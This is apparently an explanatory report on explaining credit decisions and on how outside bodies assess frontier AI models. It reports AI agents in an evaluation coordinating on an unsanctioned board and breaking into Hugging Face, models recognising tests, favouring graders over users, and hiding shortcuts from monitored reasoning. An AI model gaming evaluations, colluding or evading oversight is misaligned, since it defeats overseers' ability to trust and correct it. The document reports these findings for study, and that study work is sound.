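According to Orrick (2025), the CFPB's January 2025 report found that Black and Hispanic applicants had worse outcomes than white applicants at some credit card lenders, and suggested that the lenders' scoring models may have contributed. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending practices. A letter that gives "length of employment" as the reason for a refusal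 can be correct even if that factor is such a proxy.

American federal rules now offer less protection against this kind of gap. Regulation B recognised *disparate impact* until 21 July 2026, when a CFPB rule removing it took effect. Under disparate impact, a practice can be unlawful because it harms one group more than another without sufficient justification, even if the lender did not intend this. Intentional discrimination remains illegal. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) notes that the agency had never before held that the Act does not authorise disparate impact claims, and that it received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed.

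The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) that courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of the Act. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association sued over the rule on 29 October. While the rule stands, the lender in the example must give accurate reasons for all 750 refusals, but Regulation B does not require it to justify an unintended gap between the two groups.

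## Who assesses frontier AI models, and what they are shown

*Frontier models* are the most capable general-purpose AI models. A lender's scorecard only predicts who will repay, but people use the same frontier model to draft letters, write software, discuss symptoms and, when it works as an *agent*, carry out long tasks with little supervision. The developer can't list every use in advance, so no assessor can test a representative sample of them. European Union officials gained legal powers to inspect such models in August 2026, but most other outside assessors see only what the developer agrees to show them.

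### Criteria without a pass mark

Assessors can't check every use of a model, so they concentrate on the worst harms. For a model that can write software unattended for a day, an assessor would ask whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, whether it tends to deceive people or ignore instructions, how well its safeguards prevent misuse, and whether someone could steal it.

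| Criterion | Main evidence | What explanatory information adds |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Difficult tasks, set by experts who try to get the best from the model | Whether the model failed because it lacked the ability or because it did not try |
| Tendency to misbehave | Tests that tempt the model; records of real use | Why it behaved as it did, and whether it had recognised the test |
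| Strength of safeguards | Attempts to get past them | Weak points that nobody has attacked yet |
| Security | Trial attacks; inspection of the company's procedures | Who could copy the model, and how |

Capabilities are the easiest to test, but a poor result can be misleading. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, points out that an agent is a model plus a *harness*, the programs around it that help it carry out tasks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that a weak model with a good harness may do better than a strong model with a poor one. An assessor who uses a crude harness may therefore underestimate what a determined user could do.

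Misbehaviour is harder to rule out because it may be rare. An assessor who runs the model 10,000 times and sees no misbehaviour can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A company that gives the model ten million tasks a day could still have 3,000 incidents a day. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, but some models can recognise when they are being tested.

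Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, gives this problem as one reason not to rely on tests of the finished model. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that a developer's staff may use a dangerous model long before the public can. Many risks also depend on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model and how it responds to a warning.

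Aviation regulators can compare a design with a target such as one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but frontier models have no equivalent target. The researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because they do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could verify or disprove. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Even good scores on existing tests may show only that the model learned in training to do well on them. Assessors can still report their findings, but whether the risk is acceptable remains a matter of opinion.

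### Government assessors

Two kinds of government body assess frontier models. One can legally demand information, while the other tests models by agreement with the developer.

| Body | What it can require | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Documents, access to models, corrective measures | The model, including source code | Findings that do not reveal trade secrets |
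| California | Published safety plans and release reports; incident reports | What developers publish or report | Yearly anonymised summaries of incidents, from 2027 |
| New York, from January 2027 | Similar plans and reports | What developers publish or report | Yearly reports |
| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing | Whatever a developer agrees to show | Its research, and test results within the terms agreed |
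| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Nothing | Whatever a developer agrees to show, and any model that anyone can download | Its evaluations, within the terms agreed |

#### The European Union

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which do not need the conformity assessment required for high-risk systems. All providers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) notes. The Act presumes that a model has *systemic risk* if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them (including by attacking them), reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They do not need anyone's approval to release these models.

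The AI Office can demand documents under Article 91. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can then require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

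These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who helped to steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of a serious incident at OpenAI from a company blog post, and he urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai). The Commission has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which could help the small unit decide where to look.

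The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) details how providers can meet the Act's broad duties. Signing it is voluntary, but providers that follow it can use it to demonstrate compliance, while others must do so another way. Its safety and security chapter covers only models with systemic risk. A provider must consider four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. The provider decides in advance how much of each risk it will accept, then sends the AI Office a report in which it argues that the new model is within those limits.

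The chapter also normally calls for independent outside evaluators. A provider can do without them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searches properly and finds nobody qualified. The second exception may apply quite often while so few organisations can do the work. The chapter does not require a model to be explainable, but it lists transparency into a model's written reasoning as an example of an emerging safety measure, so a provider could offer that as part of its case.

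#### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. It covers developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and its heavier duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and state with each new model how much outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require an outside assessment, so a company can report that they weren't involved at all.

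California can penalise a company up to $1 million per violation for breaking the plan it wrote or making false statements about its risks. Beyond what they publish, large developers must regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. This partly addresses Apollo Research's concern that models can be dangerous before release, although officials see only the company's account.

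New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is similar. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California for incidents that pose no immediate danger to life. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the law.

#### The British and American institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute is a research body within a government department. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of NIST, the American measurement agency. Both employ people who can test models for dangerous capabilities, but they rely on developers to give them access to unreleased models voluntarily. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, OpenAI said it had worked with both bodies. Outside assessors of its o3 model received early versions as well as the versions being considered for release.

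In June 2026, an American executive order asked companies to let the government assess frontier models for up to 30 days before release. The scheme is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The White House finalised a framework for the tests in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September, so outsiders could not tell what tests a model had passed.

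At the end of September, the White House announced a further order and an accord with the industry, and the vice president stressed that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). In June, though, the government had acted without agreement, issuing an order that led Anthropic to shut down two models. Officials cited a risk of *jailbreaking*, or tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards, but Anthropic considered the risk minimal (Crosman, 2026, *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order*). A company in that position might reasonably want to know what evidence would satisfy the government, and a published test would help.

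### METR's access at Anthropic

Some developers now let *embedded evaluators* work inside the company. One of the main evaluators is METR, a nonprofit that measures the capabilities and risks of frontier models. Its earlier reviews of Anthropic's risk reports relied mostly on the company's written case, and they show how much an outsider can learn that way.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4.6 model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR objected that the sample was too small and the questions too crude, and that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low because of other evidence, including its own tests, but would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original evidence alone.

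*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a later and lighter review, relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report from August. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but did neither.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR staff received company equipment, office space and access to internal tools similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have. Under the new terms, Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents the arrangement as a way to account publicly for its decisions without publishing material that would help criminals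 or competitors.

METR published its first results on 5 November, after examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because faster progress leaves less time to find a new model's faults. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. It describes Anthropic's right to redact as covering any non-public information in the post, which seems broader than a few predefined categories.

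With closer access, METR therefore knew much more than its readers. The lighter review had no redactions, but it also contained little that Anthropic would have needed to hide. Readers of the November assessment have to take more on trust, though they know how much is missing.

The access did let METR check a public statement. Anthropic had stated in August that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain and described a speedup of more than two times as plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was true by that figure but gave a different impression.

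The difference matters because Anthropic uses such estimates to decide when a model needs stricter precautions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

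OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes narrower access, in which each assessor sees only what its task requires.

| Assessor | Task | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against OpenAI's intentions, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a planned test of its monitoring | Independent findings |
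| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect faults such as deception | One report, covering released models only |
| Goodfire | What a model's internal activity reveals during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The agreements let assessors explain how redactions affect their conclusions, and OpenAI may not ask Apollo Research for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and describes them as essential to the pilot, in which six Apollo staff will work at OpenAI for four months.

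A stricter rule applies to conversations with employees. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo Research that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo Research can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or other evidence establishes it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo Research may disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule prevents evaluators from publishing rumors as fact, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the information that is hardest to find in documents.

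Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Starting in early December, Transluce's staff will have six weeks of access to a handful of models, existing test records and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can ask for more access, and will report publicly what OpenAI granted or refused. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends. Transluce may not publish results about at least one of the models, which is for internal use only. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings, so somebody other than OpenAI's managers will see them, but the public will not learn about the models that pose a risk before release.

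Transluce itself says this access is not comparable to an employee's. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI. That seems a fair description, because the project, though it may be useful, is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

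### Why embedded evaluators are not regulators

None of these evaluators is a regulator. They cannot fine a company, order it to fix a model or stop a release, and the company can end the arrangement. Anthropic has compared METR's staff with the bank examiners stationed at large banks. Both work inside the companies they assess, but the law requires banks to accept examiners, and a bank cannot remove one because it dislikes her findings.

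The newsletter writer SE Gyges is harsher, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has, and that METR has too few staff and too many friends in the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges is right about authority. The objection that METR is not useful is weaker, since METR found a gap between Anthropic's private and public accounts and was able to report it. It is unknown whether METR could do so again after a finding that seriously hurt the company.

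Funding raises a similar problem. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, apart from computing costs, equipment and workspace. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic acknowledges pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support them.

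### Written reasoning as evidence

In assessments of frontier models, explanations are most useful for judging a model's tendency to misbehave, because a model can pass a test either by following its instructions or by recognising that it is being tested. The most accessible evidence of why a model passed is the reasoning that many models write before they answer or act. Developers often show customers only a summary of this reasoning, so outside assessors have to negotiate for the full text. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided the full text for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of risks from agents inside AI companies.

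In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

Records of the agents' actions could establish most of that, but they would be less helpful on motive, because an agent trying to steal the answers may look in the same places as one trying to learn how the evaluation is scored. METR judged that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn about the scoring. If they had simply wanted the answers, OpenAI might have concentrated on protecting the answers better. An interest in scoring suggests a problem with what training rewards. Earlier joint work by Apollo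 Research and OpenAI also suggests this, finding that as training continues, models can increasingly favour the preferences of whatever grades them over users' instructions.

"Seemed" is the right word, because a model's stated reason is not necessarily its real one. The messages the agents sent each other are firmer evidence in one respect, because other agents could read and act on them. An investigator can therefore check whether the behaviour a message proposed followed.

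Training can also make written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An assessor who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have overestimated the model's improvement.

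Google gives this accident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. An assessor could not have told from the reasoning alone that anything was wrong with it, so assessors also need to know how the developer trained the model and whether any reward or penalty depended on that text. OpenAI has agreed to give Apollo Research records of its interventions in training, training data and monitoring results. Apollo will use these to examine whether training encouraged models to subvert their controls, and whether the relevant reasoning would be detectable if they tried.

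### Readings of internal activity

Researchers can also look for evidence in a model's *activations*, the long lists of numbers that represent what it is processing. Some tools translate these numbers into ordinary text. If a model's written reasoning discussed only a software bug but the tool produced "this looks like a test", the assessor would have a reason to doubt that the model's good behaviour would continue outside the test.

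Such a translation is a post-hoc explanation, because a separate tool produces it. It can be useful because a model trained to write acceptable reasoning may still have revealing activations. But the tool can be wrong, and nobody has a correct translation to compare its output with. An assessor can partly check the tool by telling the model something and seeing whether the tool recovers it. Success in these tests makes the tool more credible, but the hidden motives she most wants to find may be harder to detect.

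Anthropic, which has invested heavily in interpretability research, is cautious about relying on it. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey announced in December that the company's interpretability team was moving away from trying to explain neural networks completely, which had proved difficult, and towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. The team was finding it easier to translate internal activity into text, and tools that do this were forming the basis of monitors that Anthropic already runs on models in use. The team did not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

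Outside assessors therefore have good reason to investigate after a worrying translation, but little reason to stop because of a reassuring one. They still have to rely mostly on capability tests, trial attacks on safeguards and inspection of the company's procedures. For example, a member of METR's staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and found several new weaknesses without needing to know any model's internal reasoning.

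Few outsiders could repeat a reading of a model's internal activity, because they would need to run the model with access to its parameters. Developers of closed models guard these parameters because anyone who copied them could run the model. Goodfire will have such access at OpenAI but will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. The AI Office could request access under Article 92, but its 36 evaluators would need the time and equipment to use it.

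## How far an outside assessor can rely on an explanation

Both the ECB and the CJEU want explanations to be accurate, but neither specifies how an assessor could verify an explanation of an opaque model. Verification is hardest for post-hoc explanations. Experiments suggest that an assessor can use them to look for problems, but should not clear a model because its explanations look reasonable.

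### What an assessor needs

Suppose a lender refuses a woman a loan and shows an examiner a chart indicating that her low income and heavy use of credit cards raised her predicted risk of default. The examiner needs the chart to be faithful to the model. The examiner also needs *stability*, meaning that an applicant with almost the same details would get almost the same chart, unless the model treats the two applicants differently.

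In its narrow technical sense, *completeness* means that the inputs' shares add up to the whole difference between this prediction and some starting point. The examiner also needs the chart to show every input that mattered, because a chart can add up correctly and still hide one. Finally, she would like other reasonable methods to agree with the chart, since otherwise the lender could have shown her a different one.

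Stability, completeness and agreement do not guarantee that an explanation is faithful. A method that attributed every refusal to income would be perfectly stable, even if the model refused people for other reasons. Faithfulness is not always enough either, since the clinicians who saw heat maps of a biased model still mostly followed its mistakes.

### One formula, several answers

The lender's chart may well come from SHAP, which uses a formula older than machine learning. In 1951, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. Each member's share is the amount by which earnings rise when that person joins, averaged over every order in which the team could assemble. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied this to models, treating the inputs as the team and the prediction as the earnings. The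 share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out i. There are n inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the average prediction when the model has only the inputs in S. The fraction is the proportion of orderings of the n inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Most models can't run with some of their inputs missing, so the analyst fills the gaps with values from a *reference group*, such as other applicants. The choice of group can change the explanation.

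Suppose the lender's model predicts an 8% risk of default for people with both a low income and high card use, and 2% for everyone else. The refused woman has both traits. Two inputs can be added in only two orders, so each trait's share is the average of what it adds when it comes first and when it comes second.

An applicant with neither her low income nor her high card use has a 2% risk. Adding low income first leaves the risk at 2%, but adding it after high card use raises the risk to 8%. The average increase is 3 percentage points, so low income gets 3 points, and high card use gets 3 points by the same calculation.

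Now compare her with a population in which 20% of people have a low income and 50% have high card use, independently of each other. One person in ten has both, so the average risk is 2.6%. Among people with her income, half would have high card use, for an average of 5%. Among people with her card use, a fifth would have a low income, for an average of 3.2%. The shares are

income: ½ × (5 − 2.6) + ½ × (8 − 3.2) = 3.6 points

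card use: ½ × (3.2 − 2.6) + ½ × (8 − 5) = 1.8 points

| Reference group | Starting risk | Income | Card use |
|---|---|---|---|
| An applicant with neither trait | 2% | 3 points | 3 points |
| 20% low income, 50% high card use | 2.6% | 3.6 points | 1.8 points |
| 50% low income, 20% high card use | 2.6% | 1.8 points | 3.6 points |

All three answers follow the formula, and in each the shares add up to the full difference. But income is as important as card use in one answer, twice as important in another, and half as important in the third. In this model, a trait receives a larger share when it is rarer in the reference group.

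Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing a model's output among its inputs has three properties they considered desirable. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) reports that some researchers speculated, partly because of such guarantees, that Shapley methods might be the only ones that comply with the GDPR. But the division is unique only after someone has decided what to substitute for a missing input.

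Merrick and Taly found the same effect in a model trained on data from Lending Club, an American lender. The model gave a high-income borrower a default score of 0.28, high enough for a refusal. Her credit score, income and debts seemed to contribute nothing when she was compared with all applicants, but each contributed 0.02 or 0.03 when she was compared with accepted applicants. The number of accounts she had recently opened was the largest factor in both comparisons, but the rest of the list changed. The CFPB similarly lets American lenders compare a refused applicant either with applicants who barely passed or with all applicants.

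Another of their examples shows how an explanation could mislead someone checking for discrimination. An imaginary removal firm uses a model that recommends hiring every man and no women. In its data, 10% of applicants are women, none of them good at lifting, 40% are men who are not good at lifting, and 50% are men who are. For a man who lifts well, SHAP as Lundberg and Lee defined it gives sex and lifting ability equal shares of the credit for the recommendation. The model ignores lifting ability, but it gets a share because every good lifter in the data is a man. KernelSHAP, a common variant that treats the inputs as independent, gives lifting ability no credit. An examiner who saw only the equal shares might think the firm cared about lifting ability.

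### How often explanations disagree or change

Disagreement of this kind is common. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, on a scale where 1 means two methods ranked the inputs identically and 0 means their rankings were unrelated. The paper also cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can meet all of a small set of reasonable requirements, so better software will not end the disagreement.

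Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution depends on assumptions, such as what a missing input means and what the analyst compares the prediction with. Asking which of two methods is correct is therefore usually a mistake. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these assumptions. A checklist would let an examiner see that two charts answer different questions, though she would still have to decide which question is legally relevant.

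Methods disagree partly because inputs interact, as income and card use do here, or are correlated, as sex and lifting are. *GRANITE* (2026) describes a way to search for groups of cases in which the methods agree. An examiner could then check the other cases more closely, but she should still check those where the methods agree. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of models that detect floods in radar images, treats strong disagreement as a warning and adds that methods can agree and still be wrong.

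Explanations can also change when the input hardly does. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured the largest change in an explanation relative to the change in the input:

L(x) = max ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

A stable explanation method gives similar explanations for similar inputs. The methods of the time mostly did badly by this standard. In one case, researchers altered a photograph of a dog so slightly that people could hardly see the difference. The model's confidence moved only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the explanation was very different. The researchers also note that a model may itself depend on irrelevant details that vary from case to case. A faithful explanation of such a model would be unstable, and an assessor would want to know about that instability.

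In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a newer and much larger test, using six language models to classify film reviews and news items. They identified the most important word in each text by removing one word at a time and recording how far the model's confidence fell. Then they altered the texts, for example by adding typing errors, deleting words or translating them into German and back, and checked whether the most important word had changed. They ran 64,800 such comparisons.

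| Model | Parameters | Top word changed | Top word changed, same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 47.5% | 47.1% |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 14.7% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 15.0% | 13.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 11.9% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 8.3% | 7.5% |

BERT and RoBERTa almost always kept the same prediction after the text was altered, but the word ranked most important changed nearly half the time. Some of those changes were probably legitimate, since deleting words sometimes removes the most important one. Translation and synonym substitution, which preserve the meaning, changed the top-ranked word in only about 2% or 3% of cases for either kind of model. Zhang and colleagues at the software company Workday report that auditors objected when a corrected typing error changed the stated reason for a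 risk flag.

The larger models' explanations were much more stable, but these models have a different design from BERT and RoBERTa, so the study can't show how much of the improvement comes from size. Explaining a decision this way with the 70-billion-parameter model cost 636 times as much as with BERT. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model's explanations can be stable and consistently misleading.

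*How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) proposes judging explanation methods by their stability and agreement. Each method should give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for clearly different ones. An assessor would then check whether the methods that pass agree about the same case. Requiring different explanations for different cases catches methods that are stable because they ignore the model. For instance, some heat maps look much the same whether they come from a trained network or from one with random settings.

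An explanation that fails these criteria is unreliable, but Schuster and Boge stress that one that passes may still be wrong. They leave the assessor to decide how much similarity is enough, and their study contains no experiments. The criteria also apply only to methods with the same goal. The three rows of shares for the refused woman differ, although none was miscalculated.

### Tests with a known correct answer

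Explanation methods are hard to check on real data because nobody knows the right explanation to compare their results with. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), a study of heat maps, points out that a model may rely on shortcuts no person would think of, so the right explanation is uncertain even for a photograph of a bird. The study instead uses test images of simple shapes on crowded backgrounds, where the model very likely responds to the shape.

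Many evaluations of explanations use people's opinions as the right answer. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists 119 works that compare explanations with a reference answer supplied by the dataset. In 69 of them, people had marked what they thought was important. Comparing an explanation with their markings tests only whether it is plausible. The other 50 used artificial data whose rule the researchers knew.

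Artificial data can mislead too. Suppose researchers generate loan records in which only income affects default, but people with low incomes mostly live in one district. A model trained on these records might learn to predict default from the district instead. An explanation that named income would then match the rule used to generate the data but be wrong about the model. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) criticises several earlier tests for defining the correct explanation without reference to the model.

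*XAI-Units* (2025) avoids this by building small models by hand, so that researchers know what each one computes, and using them like unit tests for software. The removal firm's model would make a good unit test for an assessor interested in discrimination, because a suitable method should give lifting a share of zero. The refused woman's model would make a poor one, because there is no single correct way to divide the blame, even though anyone can read its rule in full. Passing such tests shows only that a method works on small models, while a bank may want to use it on 600 decision trees.

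### When the two sides have opposed interests

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that ambiguity defeats post-hoc explanation when the party explaining and the party examining want different things. Engineers who are debugging their own model want the most informative explanation they can get. A lender that expects a refused applicant to challenge its decision has a reason to prefer one that she can't contest. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

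1. An explanation helps someone contest a decision, or do better next time, only if it is true.
2. A complicated model generally has no single true reason for a decision, so several explanations are equally defensible.
3. The provider chooses the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and the model, and each choice can change the explanation.
4. The provider can therefore pick an explanation that suits it, and an examiner can't prove that the choice was wrong.
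5. An examiner who can't query the model can't check the explanation, and one who can query it would do better to test its decisions directly.

They support this with experiments on standard datasets. On German credit data, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. On medical data, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction quite differently for each model. They also trained one model on correct diagnoses of breast tumours and another on random diagnoses, and the SHAP charts for the two were hard to tell apart. Providers can also manipulate explanations deliberately, but the argument holds even if they are honest.

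The second step proves less than it seems to, because ambiguity is a serious objection to rankings and percentages but a weaker one to specific claims about what the model would have done. No ranking of income and card use is uniquely right. But the statement "with a higher income or lower card use, your predicted risk would have been 2%" is true whichever reference group the lender prefers, and an examiner can check it with two queries. The lender could still choose which true statement to make, as it could with the hundred counterfactuals.

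An outside assessor who sees only a sample of decisions and their explanations may be unable to check whether the explanations are right. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies an auditor in this position, which a consumer group might be in if refused applicants pooled their letters. The paper treats an explanation as a simple rule that should match the model for similar cases. To check the rule, the auditor needs to see other cases that it covers, and the number of cases she must collect grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the smallest share of the population that any explanation covers. If an explanation covers one applicant in a million, 10,000 letters will almost never include another applicant it covers.

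They also constructed an example in which any explanation of a certain common type is either wrong for at least a sixth of the cases it covers or covers only a tiny share of the population. With 20 inputs, that share is at most about one in 1.2 billion. The problem may be less severe with real data, and their framework does not include Shapley methods. They conclude that in complex settings an auditor needs more access to the model, and that even an explanation that passes an audit may mislead in some other way.

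*XAudit* (2022) found in experiments that explanations considerably reduced the average number of queries an audit needed, so Bordt and colleagues go too far in calling explanations useless once an examiner can query the model. However, *XAudit* leaves incorrect explanations to future research. Its findings therefore support using explanations that the examiner has reason to trust, and a hostile lender's chart would not be one of them.

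### Using models that people can read

Rudin responds that high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of opaque models with explanations. She argues that an explanation that always matched an opaque model would amount to the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. She also disputes the common assumption that readable models are less accurate, at least for records with meaningful inputs such as income and past payments.

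Using a readable model is the best answer to doubts about faithfulness, because the model is its own explanation. It also works well for finding errors, such as the pneumonia model's rule about asthma. Bordt and colleagues expect that much of their criticism doesn't apply to readable models, though in 2022 they knew of no research on such models where the parties have opposing interests.

Even with a model as readable as the refused woman's, which has one rule, the lender would still have to decide how to rank the reasons for refusing her. If several readable models are equally accurate, the lender can also choose the one whose rules look most innocent. Readable models also cannot realistically replace frontier models. But Rudin's advice fits credit scoring well, and a regulator could reasonably ask a lender to justify using an opaque model, as the ECB does for capital models.

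### Fixing the method and reference group in advance

A regulator could instead specify one method and one reference group before anyone knows the results. Merrick and Taly recommend choosing the reference group to fit the question. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes, drawing on social science research, that people usually explain an event by contrast, asking "Why P rather than Q?" A refused applicant presumably wants to know why the lender refused her when it accepted others, so accepted applicants would be a sensible reference group.

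The rules would also have to cover sample size. When Merrick and Taly explained one prediction of bicycle rentals by comparing it with 100 others, the 95% interval for the average effect of the hour ran from −36 to 15 rentals, but when they used the full test set, it ran from 0 to about 5. The small average was still misleading, because the hour was the largest factor in over 60% of the individual comparisons, sometimes raising the prediction and sometimes lowering it.

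Fixing all this would stop a lender from trying several charts and submitting the most convenient one, but the lender would still choose the model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) used SHAP throughout and found that models which agree on their predictions can get different explanations. These differences may be accurate, since two models can reach the same prediction in different ways. A lender could still pick the model with the most presentable explanations, so an assessor should also ask which other models the lender tried and why it rejected them.

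### Letting the assessor run the tool

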